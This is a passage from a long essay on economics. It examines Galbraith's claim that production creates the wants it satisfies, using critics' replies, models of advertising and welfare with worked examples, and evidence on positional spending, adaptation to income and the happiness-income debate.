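The British Labour politician C. A. R. Crosland, a friendlier critic, had made Hayek's main point three years earlier in his review of the book for Partisan Review (1958), headed *Land of Plenty*. He listed things that people came to want only after somebody had pushed them. In most countries, he observed, much of the population wanted education so little that the state had to compel it. Governments had to publicize immunization against typhoid and diphtheria because demand was weak. He himself had no desire for opera at 18, and was glad that other people later gave him one. Advertisers had stirred up the demand for refrigerators and washing machines, which then spared their owners much drudgery.

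Hayek remarked in 1961 that Labour's intellectuals were Galbraith's most enthusiastic readers. Crosland, for example, ended his review by calling himself "wholeheartedly a Galbraith disciple".

The immunization example refutes Galbraith's shorter argument, because a parent may need a lot of persuading to want something that saves a child's life. It is a weaker objection to his main argument. Health officials usually defend a vaccine by pointing to the deaths it prevents rather than to how urgently people want it, so Galbraith can accept their case without giving up any of his premises.

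Rothbard accused Galbraith of a double standard. Government agencies advertise too, Rothbard observed, and Galbraith wanted a large expansion of education that would increase the demand for books and art. If created wants cannot justify making detergent, it is hard to see how they can justify building schools. Galbraith can give the same reply here, that schools do children good whether or not they want to go.

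But manufacturers can give the same reply. A firm that sells washing machines can defend them by pointing to the hours they save, without mentioning wants. Galbraith's main argument therefore works only against people whose only defense of a product is that customers want it. Many economists defended production in general that way in 1958, so the argument was worth making, but it doesn't settle whether any particular product is worth producing.

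Crosland thought that Galbraith did not need the distinction between spontaneous and created wants. It seemed to him common sense, and most Americans would have agreed, that the latest additions to their country's output mattered less than those of a century earlier, whichever kind of want they served. This may well be true, but Galbraith had said that nobody could prove that comparison, and he had introduced the distinction to avoid relying on it.

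Crosland also thought the argument held only if Americans kept the extra output for themselves. If they sent it abroad as wheat for India or machinery for Ghana, he wrote in Partisan Review, the case for maximum production would be as strong as it had been a hundred years before. He doubted they would, because he thought politics limited foreign aid more than production did.

### Who gets the credit?

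Hayek and Crosland are right that a want's origin does not determine its worth, and one of Galbraith's own images supports them. He compares economists to a kindly person who collects money for hospital beds but refuses to notice that the town doctor is hitting pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. The doctor is the sole cause of the pedestrians' need for beds, but they still need them badly, and nobody would call that need contrived.

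The image does support a weaker claim, that the doctor deserves no credit for treating people he ran over. To find out whether he has done the town any good, we have to compare his patients with people he never hit. Comparing them with victims he left untreated would make him look better than he should. Likewise, if production creates a want and then satisfies it, the fair comparison is with a life in which the want never arose.

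Nasal decongestant sprays offer a milder version of Frankfurt's case of the addict. A spray clears a blocked nose, but after too many days of use the nose may block up again as each dose wears off, sometimes worse than before, so the user takes another. The user urgently wants the next dose and gets real relief from it, but would have been better off stopping in time. If the manufacturer sold more bottles to people in this state, it would satisfy more of their wants but leave them worse off.

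A taste for novels is different. A keen reader with nothing to read on a long train journey feels a lack that a non-reader does not. But the reader gets more from a novel than relief from wanting one, and most readers would not give up the taste to avoid ever missing a book again. So the novels seem to have done some good, even compared with a life in which the taste never arose.

Galbraith overlooks this difference when he writes that production "only fills a void that it has itself created". Suppose someone has ten wants and can satisfy eight. Production then creates three new wants and satisfies them all, so the person can satisfy eleven of thirteen wants and still has two unmet. If the three new satisfactions were worth having, as the novels were, the person is better off, even though the number of unmet wants hasn't changed. The void is a fair description of the spray, but as a general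 theory it relies on a picture of the good life that Knight had rejected in 1922, in which the best wants are the easiest to satisfy.

Hayek's example of literature shows that some created wants are worth having, but this is consistent with Galbraith's weaker claim, which is only that higher output *may* leave people no better off. Hayek's point that no producer determines what people want doesn't help much against that claim either. The person with the blocked nose can choose freely between several brands, but can't choose never to have started using them.

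Hayek's best answer would be that people learn. They read the warning on the packet, or a friend tells them about it, and they stop. This must happen often, and it is the kind of learning from other people's experience that he thought Galbraith had ignored. But the answer depends on how quickly people correct their mistakes, and Hayek gives no evidence about that. Galbraith also gives no evidence about how much of a rich country's output resembles the spray. Without it, he cannot support the squirrel's wheel as a picture of the whole economy, because satisfying many created wants, including the want for a washing machine, does make people better off.

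Later writers on Galbraith have kept the two issues apart. Dutt (2008), in *The Dependence Effect, Consumption and Happiness*, distinguishes the objection that firms cannot create wants without consumers' consent from an objection that applies even if they can. The distinction is useful because people can consent to a purchase that does them no good, as the user of the spray does with every dose. They also sometimes benefit from wants that others gave them without asking, as Crosland did with opera.

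Dutt also built a model in which the harm comes from paying for the new wants. Advertising leads workers to spend more, and at first this may raise their incomes, because the extra spending increases demand for what they make. But they also want to keep up with richer people, so they borrow. In time their interest payments shift income to the lenders, who save more of it, and demand falls. The workers could enjoy everything they buy and still end up worse off than if they had never wanted it. Hayek's example of literature does not rule this out. The model shows that this could happen, but not that it has.

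Douglas (2016), in *Contrived desires, affluence, and welfare*, argues that Galbraith's dependence effect supports redistribution without requiring comparisons between different people's satisfaction. The economist A. C. Pigou had argued for moving wealth from the rich to the poor because the poor would get more satisfaction from it, and critics replied that nobody can prove that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Douglas's reasoning seems to be that a rich person's last few thousand pounds go largely on wants that production has contrived, so society could do without the goods and the wants together.

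That might work for wants that have not formed yet. If nobody has persuaded a banker to want a bigger yacht, the banker loses nothing when the shipyard builds a ferry instead. It works less well for wants people already have. Someone who has learned to love opera and can no longer afford a seat has lost something, wherever that love came from. Douglas could show that a poor family's gain outweighs that loss only by making the comparison he hoped to avoid.

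## How can welfare be judged when tastes themselves change?

Galbraith's milder claim was that producing more may leave a rich country no better off. Testing this requires measuring how well off people are, which is the job of welfare economics. Welfare economists commonly assume that choices are a reliable guide to preferences, and they count people as better off when they get what they prefer (Fumagalli 2022, *Preferences versus opportunities*). So if a man would have paid £90 for a coat and gets it for £60, they record a gain of £30, known as consumer surplus.

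This method requires stable preferences. If someone's tastes change between two choices, neither choice shows whether they were better off before or after the change. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote Milton Friedman's defence of taking wants as fixed, which he called "primarily a case of division of labor", in which economists trace what follows from a given set of wants and psychologists explain how the wants arose. That is sensible enough for predicting how a frost will affect the price of oranges, but it doesn't help anyone judge an advertisement, because the change in wants is what has to be judged.

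### Ana's watch

A watch costs £60. Ana thinks it is worth £40, so she doesn't buy it. After seeing an advertisement, she is willing to pay up to £90 and buys the watch. Her surplus is £30 by the usual calculation.

But the advertisement could have worked in two ways. In case A, it adds £50 to her enjoyment of the watch, perhaps because she now thinks of racing drivers whenever she checks the time. In case B, it makes her feel £50 worse when she goes without the watch, perhaps because she now sees a bare wrist as a sign of failure, but adds nothing to her enjoyment of owning it. The table shows her wellbeing relative to its level before the advertisement, minus anything she pays for the watch.

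| | Without the watch | With the watch | Gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advertisement | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Case A: more enjoyment | 0 | +30 | +30 |
| Case B: going without hurts | −50 | −20 | +30 |

In case A, Ana ends up £30 better off than before the advertisement. In case B, she ends up £20 worse off, but buying is still the right decision because not buying would leave her £50 worse off. She behaves the same way in both cases. She refuses the watch at £60 before the advertisement, accepts it at that price afterwards, and would refuse it at £91.

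Sales data cannot distinguish the two cases. Each figure in case B is £50 lower than in case A, but what Ana buys depends only on the difference between having the watch and not having it, which is the same in both cases. As with the patients of Galbraith's doctor, the fair comparison is with her position before she wanted the watch, and she never got to choose whether to see the advertisement.

Judging welfare always by old tastes, or always by new ones, gives the wrong answer in some cases. By her old tastes, Ana lost £20 by paying £60 for something worth £40. By her new tastes, she gained £30. These results are the same in cases A and B, so using her old tastes gives the wrong answer in A and using her new tastes gives the wrong answer in B. Judging by old tastes would also imply that someone who came to love Jane Austen had wasted money on the novels, while judging by new ones would imply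 that the nasal-spray user benefits from every dose.

### Stable tastes and changing goods

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) tried to remove the problem by proposing that people's basic tastes are stable and much alike. In their theory, people ultimately want things such as prestige or good health, which they produce from the goods they buy, their time and their knowledge. On this view, advertising changes how much prestige a watch yields.

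In simple form, Z = g × x, where x is the number of watches, g is the prestige each one yields, and Z is the total prestige. The price of a unit of prestige is the price of a watch divided by g. Suppose a watch costs £60 and a unit of prestige is always worth £10 to Ana. Before the advertisement, the watch yields 4 units, so she would pay up to £40 for it, but each unit would cost her £15. Afterwards, it yields 9 units, so she would pay up to £90, and each unit costs about £6.67. Her taste for prestige hasn't changed, but she now buys the watch because prestige has become cheaper.

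Stigler and Becker explain acquired tastes similarly. Someone who listens to a lot of good music gets better at appreciating it, so each hour of listening yields more. By contrast, each use of heroin makes future euphoria harder to produce, and the user may take more and more while getting less and less out of it. They add that a user who accurately foresaw these effects and took heroin anyway would be worse off if someone prevented it. That follows from their assumptions, but it leaves open how many users foresee these effects accurately.

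If basic tastes never change, we can measure Ana's welfare before and after the advertisement on one scale. The numbers above put her in case A, but only if the watch really yields what she thinks it does. Stigler and Becker allow that the knowledge people get from advertising may be "real or fancied". If the watch impresses nobody and still yields 4 units, Ana has paid £60 for £40 worth of prestige, and the theory explains her purchase equally well. Stigler and Becker offered the theory as a reply to Galbraith's claim that advertising creates desires, and that reply can succeed without showing that advertising benefits anyone.

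To keep the model simple, they also assume that one firm's advertising does not affect the value of what its competitors sell. This leaves little room for advertisements that work by lowering the value of something else, but their general approach doesn't require the assumption. An advertisement that halved the prestige of last year's watch could push the watch's owner into buying a new one and leave them worse off, without changing their basic tastes. So case B can happen even if Stigler and Becker are right that tastes are stable.

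### Does a firm advertise too much?

In 1978 Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman instead accepted that advertising changes tastes and looked for a conclusion that would hold whether welfare was judged by people's tastes before or after the advertising. They found, as Bagwell (2003) explains in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, that a monopolist whose advertising raises the price advertises too much, even by the tastes people have after seeing the advertisements.

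A second customer, Ben, shows why. Before the campaign he would have paid £80 for the watch, and he was already buying one at £60, for a surplus of £20. The campaign raises what he would pay by £50, as it does for Ana, and the maker raises the price to £70. By Ben's old tastes, his surplus falls from £20 to £10. By his new tastes, the watch is worth £130, so his surplus falls from £70 at the old price to £60 at the new one. He loses £10 by either standard, as long as we use the same one before and after. The maker gains that £10, so society as a whole loses nothing by the transfer, but it helps make the campaign profitable.

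For a small increase in advertising, this gives a simple formula:

change in welfare ≈ change in profit − (units already sold × rise in price)

Suppose a firm sells 1,000 watches, and slightly more advertising lets it charge £61 instead of £60 and raises its profit by £400 after advertising costs. Its existing customers pay £1,000 more, so welfare falls by about £600, but the firm still advertises because its profit rises. A profit-maximising firm keeps increasing its advertising until a little more adds nothing to profit, and at that point the only effect on welfare is the customers' loss. New customers hardly affect this calculation, because people persuaded to buy by a small campaign were already close to indifferent. Ana's change is much too large for this approximation, so in her case the result depends heavily on which tastes we use.

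Fisher and McGowan (1979) objected to this formula in *Advertising and Welfare*. According to Bagwell, they argued that buyers may really value the prestige that advertising gives a product. Ben now values his watch at £130 instead of £80, but the formula leaves out the extra £50. If that gain is real, the formula needs another term for existing customers' added enjoyment, and Ben is £40 better off after the campaign rather than £10 worse off.

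Adding that term can reverse the conclusion. If a campaign in one of Bagwell's models adds £20 to the keenest buyer's enjoyment of a watch, the price rises by £10, but the average existing buyer's enjoyment rises by over £15. The monopolist then advertises too little, because it cannot charge customers for all the enjoyment its advertising adds.

Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, found a gap in Dixit and Norman's argument unrelated to prestige. They assume that the people who would value the watches most after the campaign were already getting them before it. This is generally false when there is more than one customer, so a campaign may do some good by getting watches to the people who now want them most.

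Whether to count Ben's £50 depends on whether the campaign works as in case A or case B. In case A he enjoys his watch more, and Fisher and McGowan are right about him. In case B he enjoys it exactly as before but would feel worse without it, so the price rise is simply a loss to him, and Dixit and Norman are right. They may even understate the campaign's harm. A third person, Cal, would have paid £5 for the watch before the campaign and would pay £55 now, but he still doesn't buy it. In case B he is £50 worse off, but the formula leaves him out because he isn't a customer.

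Even the assumption that advertising raises prices is shaky, since Bagwell finds mixed evidence for it where several firms compete. But competition also gives firms another reason to overspend on advertising, because part of what each firm gains is business taken from its rivals. Dixit and Norman found that advertising may then be excessive even when it lowers the price.

### Advertisements as goods and bads

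Becker and Murphy's (1993) *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* can account for Cal's case. It assumes that tastes are stable but includes the advertisement itself among the things people have tastes about. The advertisement is a complement to the product, as popcorn is to a film, meaning that having one makes people want the other more.

An advertisement is a complement to the watch if it increases the difference that owning the watch makes to Ana. In both cases it raises that difference from £40 to £90, so it is a complement. A complement can be either a good, which people would pay to have, or a bad, which they would put up with only if paid. If Ana knew in advance how the advertisement would affect her, she would pay up to £30 to see it in case A, but would want to be paid at least £20 to see it in case B.

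When Galbraith died in 2006, the New York Times obituary suggested that Becker and Stigler had disproved his view of advertising. *Becker and Murphy on advertising* (Quiggin, 2006) replied that Becker and Murphy's model supports Galbraith's view in most respects. An advertisement that makes people discontented with what they own is just as much a complement to the advertised product as one that makes a pair of shoes feel like a basketball star's.

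Becker and Murphy said much the same. *Accounting for Tastes*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Murphy taught, quotes their view that many advertisements "lower utility and yet raise demand for the advertised goods". These advertisements cause anxiety, envy or guilt, which raise demand much as a divorce can raise someone's demand for drink. Becker thought this view was in some ways easier to reconcile with how consumers behave than the assumption that advertisements raise utility.

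Becker therefore preferred to say that television programmes compensate viewers for the advertisements, not, as most people would say, that the advertisements pay for the programmes. In case B, the advertisement leaves Ana £20 worse off. If she watches it in return for an episode worth £25 to her, she comes out £5 ahead. If she sees it on the side of a bus, she gets nothing to offset the loss. Bagwell notes that the usual models leave out advertisements that people dislike and can't avoid, and that including them would strengthen the case that firms advertise too much.

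Quiggin calls billboards "an unmitigated bad", arguing that people who wanted to look at them would pay to do so. This goes too far. Nobody pays to look at a pretty shop window either, and Becker and Murphy require only that people would be willing to pay. A demand for compensation is also ambiguous. Ana may want £20 to sit through an advertisement because it makes her feel inadequate, or just because it is dull. She may also happily watch a funny one that leaves her ashamed of her wrist all week. The amount she would pay or accept therefore distinguishes case A from case B only if she can foresee how the advertisement will affect her.

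### Markets without advertisements

Advertising may not be the main way markets change tastes. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) cites studies in which personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people switch brands of food and soap. Bowles compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, which people pick up from friends and rivals more than from radio announcers.

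Economists call preferences endogenous when the economic system under study partly produces them. Bowles suggests that markets and other institutions do this in five ways. They affect how people see a choice, whether people do something for a reward or for its own sake, which norms are worth keeping, what habits of mind people develop through their work, and how people bring up and teach children. He counts something as a preference only if people carry it into new situations, so a shopper who buys less butter because the price has gone up has the same tastes as before.

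In an experiment Bowles describes, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people various tasks for less than four hours and found that their attitudes to family and society changed, though nobody had mentioned these subjects to them. In another study, herders valued independent action more than farmers did, and farmers in a mostly herding tribe valued it almost twice as much as farmers in mostly farming tribes. Bowles concedes that the evidence for few of his five effects would convince a confirmed sceptic, and that nobody knows how long such changes last after the setting that caused them is gone.

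Later experiments on rewards have had mixed results. Sethi reports in *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences* that modest payments raised COVID-19 vaccination rates in Sweden, while a randomized trial in the United States found that incentives had negative effects on hesitant people. The incentives may have changed these people's motives, but they may also have made them suspect the vaccine was risky, which would be a change in belief, not taste.

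Endogenous preferences make it hard to compare ways of life. Suppose a herding people takes up farming, and their grandchildren care much less about independence. The change was a serious loss by the herders' values but a minor one by their grandchildren's. Roads may raise a similar problem. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) discuss effects on transport preferences that last after people move house, and argue that climate policy will change preferences over the long periods it has to consider. If people like driving because they grew up in a city built for cars, their approval of its roads is weak evidence that building them was a good idea.

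Bowles also models how a taste spreads, partly because it benefits those who have it and partly because people copy whatever is common. The mix of tastes in the population stops changing when the pull of conformity towards one taste offsets the greater rewards of another. A taste can therefore last even though the people who have it do worse than those who don't. Bowles mentions blood feuds as an extreme example of such a harmful norm. He concludes that economists need a wider idea of market failure, because people's tastes affect others in ways that no contract covers, as a neighbour's generosity or smoking does. A market that encourages either one therefore affects more people than the buyer and the seller.

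### Other yardsticks

In *What to Do about Preference Change?*, Hargreaves Heap (2024) says preference change is still a "blind spot" for economics. The economist Robert Sugden avoids the problem by not using preferences to measure welfare. Under his Opportunity Criterion, as Thoma (2020) explains it, people's welfare increases whenever they keep all their old options and gain some new ones. This avoids choosing between Ana's old and new tastes. But she could buy the watch for £60 both before and after the advertisement, so by this criterion the advertisement did not change her welfare in either case.

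Other economists ask why a preference changed. A man might plan on Sunday to eat salad on Wednesday, then order chips when Wednesday comes. If he orders them because he gives too much weight to the present, it seems right to side with his plan. If hunger has changed what he wants, it is less obvious why the preference he had when well fed should decide. Krügel and Uhl (2023) argue that these two explanations have very different implications for which preferences count as rational, and that they are very hard to tell apart empirically.

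Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue that the standard approach to judging welfare runs into fundamental difficulties when choices themselves affect how people feel, through guilt, pride or anxiety. For example, a man who gives £5 to a charity collector outside a supermarket may enjoy giving, or he may give because refusing her in person is painful. If refusing is painful, he would have preferred an exit that avoided her. Which exit he uses the following week would be better evidence of his motive than the £5.

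Even a full account of Ana's feelings might not be enough to judge her welfare, because, as the philosopher Voorhoeve points out, people also care about which preferences they have. Ana could enjoy her watch in case A and still wish she were not the sort of person who cares about watches. Whether that wish should count for more than her enjoyment depends on how one decides what is really in her interest.

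### Telling the cases apart

Researchers could find out whether an advertisement works as in case A or case B. Sales, prices and profits won't show which, but people's reports of how they feel might. Witt and Schubert (2010), in *Extending the Informational Basis of Welfare Economics*, propose studying what motivates people's choices and how their preferences change, as well as the choices themselves.

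One way would be an experiment with four groups. Researchers would show the advertisement to a random half of a large sample, give watches to a random half of the people in each half, and then ask everyone for several weeks how they felt, without mentioning watches. In case A, the advertisement would make only the people with a watch happier. In case B, it would make only the people without a watch less happy. The researchers would have to hand out the watches at random, because people who choose to buy one probably differ from people who don't.

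A single advertisement presumably has a tiny effect on anyone's mood, so detecting an effect would take a very large sample or heavy advertising. The answers could also mislead, because someone who has started comparing herself with racing drivers may rate her life at 6 instead of 7 without feeling any worse.

Chicago Booth describes a study in which people paid more attention to advertisements for their car after they had bought it. Becker and Murphy argue that treating advertisements as complements can explain this. The finding fits case A better than case B, since an owner in case B gains nothing from the advertisement. But people who have just spent a lot of money may also read advertisements to reassure themselves.

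People's willingness to pay to avoid advertisements is more useful evidence if they have lived with the advertisements long enough to know how they are affected. Researchers could distinguish discontent from boredom by comparing what people would pay to avoid an advertisement with what they would pay to avoid an equally dull film that sells nothing.

For some products, researchers can look at effects on health instead of feelings. Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2016) simulated a ban on advertising potato chips and found that firms would cut prices and some consumers would switch to other junk food, partly offsetting the ban's health benefits. But health is only one of a person's interests, as Griffin's scholars showed when they chose the library over the exercise equipment.

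Most real advertisements probably mix case A with case B. If some of the extra £50 Ana will pay comes from enjoyment and the rest from the pain of going without, she ends up better off than before only if the enjoyment is worth more than £20. Researchers would then only need to find out whether enjoyment accounts for more than two-fifths of the £50. Ben already had a watch and faces a price rise of £10, so he gains if his extra enjoyment is worth more than £10. Cal doesn't buy the watch, so any pain is a loss for him.

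## How can wants keep growing without anyone steering them?

Someone trying to sell watches made the advertisement that changed Ana's mind. The loop claim, that satisfying wants produces more of them, doesn't require anyone to steer those wants. Wants might keep ahead of incomes because people compare themselves with their neighbours or get used to what they have. Their brains may also drive them to get things they don't much enjoy, and they may use a product they dislike because everyone else uses it. The evidence is much better for some of these mechanisms than for others.

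### Keeping up with the neighbours

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Veblen argued that people judge their wealth against that of the people they class themselves with. They live in "chronic dissatisfaction" while they fall short of the group's standard, and once they reach it they begin a "restless straining" to get further ahead. Veblen reasoned that if people wanted wealth only for comfort, industry might one day produce enough of it, but more production would not end a contest for rank. He accepted that people also want comfort, security and power, though he thought rivalry largely determines what they consider comfortable.

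John Maynard Keynes based a forecast on a similar idea in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), using the division between absolute and relative needs that Galbraith quoted. He conceded that relative needs, which people feel only if meeting them makes them "feel superior to" others, might be insatiable. But he expected living standards in progressive countries to be four to eight times as high within a century, and thought absolute needs might be met well before then. People would then turn to other things, and a fifteen-hour week would satisfy most people's remaining urge to work.

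Rich countries have grown roughly as Keynes predicted, but a full-time job still takes up most of the week. He may have underestimated relative needs, the desire to rank above others. People have also found new things to want that have little to do with rank, such as hip replacements, and some keep working because they like their jobs.

Keynes's definition also covers only the wish to get ahead, not the fear of falling behind. Veblen had included that fear, which can keep people spending even when they have no hope of getting ahead.

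The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in 1976 for a good whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. He likened competing for such goods to watching a parade in a crowd, where nobody sees better once everyone stands on tiptoe. The American economist Robert Frank has spent much of his career studying what people lose through this kind of competition.

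Suppose two neighbours, Dana and Eli, can each spend 10 on a larger car that is no more comfortable than their old one. Owning the larger of the two cars is worth 15 to either of them, and owning the smaller is as bad as losing 15, because it hurts their pride. The table shows how Dana ends up.

| | Eli keeps his old car | Eli buys the larger car |
|---|---|---|
| Dana keeps her old car | 0 | −15 |
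| Dana buys the larger car | +5 | −10 |

Whatever Eli does, Dana is 5 better off if she buys. The same is true for Eli, so they both buy. Neither is now ahead, and each is 10 worse off than before. Next year the showroom has an even larger car, and the payoffs are the same. Neither has made a mistake, and nobody has deceived them.

Frank's remedy is to tax this kind of spending. With a tax of 6 on the larger car, Dana would lose 1 by buying it alone. If Eli bought one, she would lose 16 by matching him and 15 by not matching him. Neither would buy the larger car, so each would save 10 and pay no tax.

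The result assumes that the larger car has no other advantages. If it were also worth 12 in comfort, both neighbours would gain 2 by buying, and the tax would do harm. So Frank needs to know how much of a good's value is positional. He asks people to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most choose the smaller house, but most would also rather have four weeks' holiday while others have six than two weeks while others have one. If people behave as they answer, those who work longer hours to buy a bigger house are giving up something they value for itself to compete for something they value partly by comparison. The choices are hypothetical, though, and people lose nothing by giving a competitive answer.

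*The effects of lottery prizes on winners and their neighbors* (2011) studies the Dutch Postcode Lottery, which picks a postal code at random each week and gives cash and a new BMW to ticket holders who live there. The great majority of winners got rid of the BMW, but their immediate neighbours became more likely to buy a car. An early version of the study put the increase at close to 7 percentage points within six months. Because the lottery picks the code at random, the increase can't be explained by people who like cars living near each other.

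Envy is an obvious explanation, but the neighbours may also have learned something useful about new cars, as Hayek argued about such cases. Those without a ticket had also just found out that one would have won them a BMW, which could have made them think about buying a car. A single purchase also isn't enough to show a loop, because researchers would have to show that the neighbours' new cars led to purchases further down the street, and that the winners then felt they had to respond.

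Bankruptcies are harder to explain as useful learning. *Does Keeping Up with the Joneses Cause Financial Distress?* (Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick, 2016) found that a 1% larger lottery prize led to 0.04% more bankruptcies among the winner's close neighbours, and found evidence that conspicuous spending was part of the reason. The published version, *Peers’ Income and Financial Distress* (2020), reports that the neighbours also borrowed more. The effect is small, since a prize twice the size would mean only about 3% more bankruptcies if the same ratio holds for large differences.

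These studies make it likely that some spending is emulation, but not that emulation accounts for most of the growth in wants. Few people buy a mattress or a painkiller to outdo the neighbours. People can also compete without buying much, as the yam growers of Ponape did. They can seek rank through their running times or their sourdough, and when a society has many such contests, more people can be ahead in something.

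### Getting used to it

Veblen noticed a second reason why gains don't satisfy for long. As people get used to a higher standard of wealth, he wrote, it stops giving them noticeably more satisfaction than the old one did. This can happen even if they don't compare themselves with their neighbours. In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell gave the idea its usual name, the hedonic treadmill.

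The Dutch economist Bernard van Praag tried to measure how much people's sense of what they need rises with their income. He asked people what income they would call sufficient, and those who earned more named higher figures. Very roughly, people who earned 10% more named a figure 6% higher.

Suppose a woman earns £30,000 and thinks £36,000 would be enough. By the time she earns £36,000, her idea of enough has risen to about £40,200. But her idea of enough rises more slowly than her income, so her income catches up with it at about £47,300. Habituation of this strength delays satisfaction but doesn't prevent it.

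Comparison with others could make it impossible for her ever to have enough. Suppose that a 10% rise in her neighbours' incomes adds another 4% to what she thinks she needs. If everyone's income then grows at the same rate, her target rises as fast as her pay, and she always has a sixth less than she thinks she needs. The 4% is invented to show how two fairly mild tendencies could together keep a whole country dissatisfied. Van Praag's own figure also needs some caution because it compares different people, and those with expensive tastes may look for better-paid jobs.

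If wants keep pace with incomes, growth should do little for a country's happiness. The American economist Richard Easterlin reported something like this in 1974. Within a country, richer people reported being happier than poorer people, but Americans on average were no happier in 1970 than in the late 1940s, although they had become much richer. Easterlin attributed this pattern, known as the Easterlin paradox, to people comparing themselves with others and to rising aspirations. He later pointed to surveys that asked Americans in 1978 and 1994 which expensive goods belonged to the good life and which they already had. Between the two surveys, people acquired more of the goods on the list, and the number they wanted grew about as much.

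Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), using data on far more countries than Easterlin had in 1974. They found that people in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones, by about as much as the difference between rich and poor people within a country would predict. In most places, satisfaction had also risen as incomes grew. Japan had often been cited as an example of growth without happiness, but its survey questions had changed over the years. After accounting for those changes, Stevenson and Wolfers found that satisfaction had risen during the post-war boom. They accepted that the United States was an exception.

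In their account, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income:

satisfaction ≈ a + b × ln(income)

So doubling an income adds the same amount to satisfaction whether it starts at £10,000 or £50,000. Each extra pound adds less than the last, but satisfaction keeps rising with income. Stevenson and Wolfers's estimates put b at roughly 0.35 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Doubling everyone's income would therefore raise average satisfaction by about a quarter of a standard deviation (0.35 × 0.69). At 2% growth a year, incomes take 35 years to double. A bad recession or a reworded survey question could easily hide such a slow rise, which may be why the dispute has lasted so long.

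Easterlin never accepted the criticism. In *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020), he and Kelsey O'Connor argued that his critics had confused short-term swings with long-term trends. Happiness falls in a slump and recovers afterwards, so a study that covers only a few years, or that includes many ex-communist countries recovering from the collapse of the 1990s, will find that happiness rises with income. They maintained that over longer periods, countries that grow faster don't become happier any faster.

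More recently, Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik proposed in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025) that people reinterpret the happiness scale as life improves, so a 7 today may describe a better life than a 7 did in 1955. Using old surveys that also asked people how they had felt in the past, they calculate that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s. This would remove the best remaining example of the paradox, but the calculation relies on memory, and people may remember the past as worse than it was.

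Individuals don't fully get used to having more money. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw, and found that the winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives. This is good evidence against the idea that people adapt completely to being richer. It's weaker evidence about economic growth, because lottery winners also get richer relative to their neighbours, which can't happen to everyone in a country at once.

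Easterlin could also be wrong about happiness even if the loop claim is right, because wants can keep multiplying and still be worth satisfying, as a keen reader's wants for books do. The happiness figures help show whether satisfying new wants does people any good. Evidence that new wants keep arising has to come from questions like those about the good life, and there is much less of it.

### Wanting without liking

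Comparison and habituation both give people some reason to want more. But the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that an animal can be driven to get something without enjoying it more than before.

Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do, and gape when they taste something bitter. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a rat likes a taste without measuring how hard it works to get it. In the 1980s, many scientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge and Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips as before when sugar touched their tongues. They seemed to have lost the drive to get food but kept the pleasure of tasting it.

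Later experiments did the opposite. Cindy Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into part of rats' brains. When a signal the rats associated with sugar came on, they pressed a lever for sugar much harder than usual, but they liked it no more than before. In 2020, Shelley Warlow, Berridge and a colleague used a laser to stimulate another part of the brain whenever a rat touched a rod that gave it an electric shock. The rats kept going back to the rod, and climbed over an obstacle to reach it.

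Berridge and Robinson think this explains much of addiction. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to anything associated with the drug, and the overreaction can last for years. An addict may then want the drug more and more while enjoying it no more, or even less. Stigler and Becker's heroin user takes larger doses because each one yields less euphoria, whereas Berridge and Robinson's user might crave the drug on seeing a syringe, without expecting any euphoria.

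Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with drugs that imitate dopamine, and some patients who take them begin to gamble, eat or shop compulsively. In 2010 the psychiatrist Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. About 17% of those taking such a drug had at least one compulsive behaviour of this kind, compared with 7% of the rest. Nearly 6% of all the patients were compulsive buyers.

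So dopamine can affect shopping. But these patients were taking a strong drug, doctors hadn't assigned it at random, and most people who took it had no such problem. The study also didn't measure whether the compulsive buyers liked what they bought.

Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv came closer to measuring that in healthy people. In *Lusting While Loathing* (2010), they let some participants try for a prize and fail. These participants were willing to pay more for the prize than others were, but were also more likely to trade it away once they had it. However, this was a small laboratory study of one prize on one day.

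The main objection to extending this work is that wanting and liking usually go together. They diverge most clearly when a drug, a laser or a surgeon interferes with the brain. The drive that Berridge and Robinson study is also triggered by cues, such as the smell of a bakery, whereas a couple who spend eight months choosing a kitchen can ask themselves along the way whether they'll like it. The research gives good reason to doubt that a strong want proves a large benefit, but it is the weakest of the four explanations for why a whole economy's wants keep growing.

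### Paying to make a product disappear

Dana and Eli would both pay to keep the larger car from ever going on sale. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) found in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that many American college students felt this way about TikTok and Instagram but kept using them.

Students who used one of the apps first named the payment they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. A computer would then draw an offer at random, and a student who took part would receive the computer's offer, not the price they had named, so they gained nothing by exaggerating. Next they named a price for quitting when the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to quit too. Finally, the researchers asked them to choose between leaving things as they were and deactivating the accounts of all the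 participants, themselves included. The others would receive just enough money to make up for their loss, so nobody had to feel guilty about choosing for them. These are the average answers:

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| To quit when the others have been asked to | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| For everyone to quit | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

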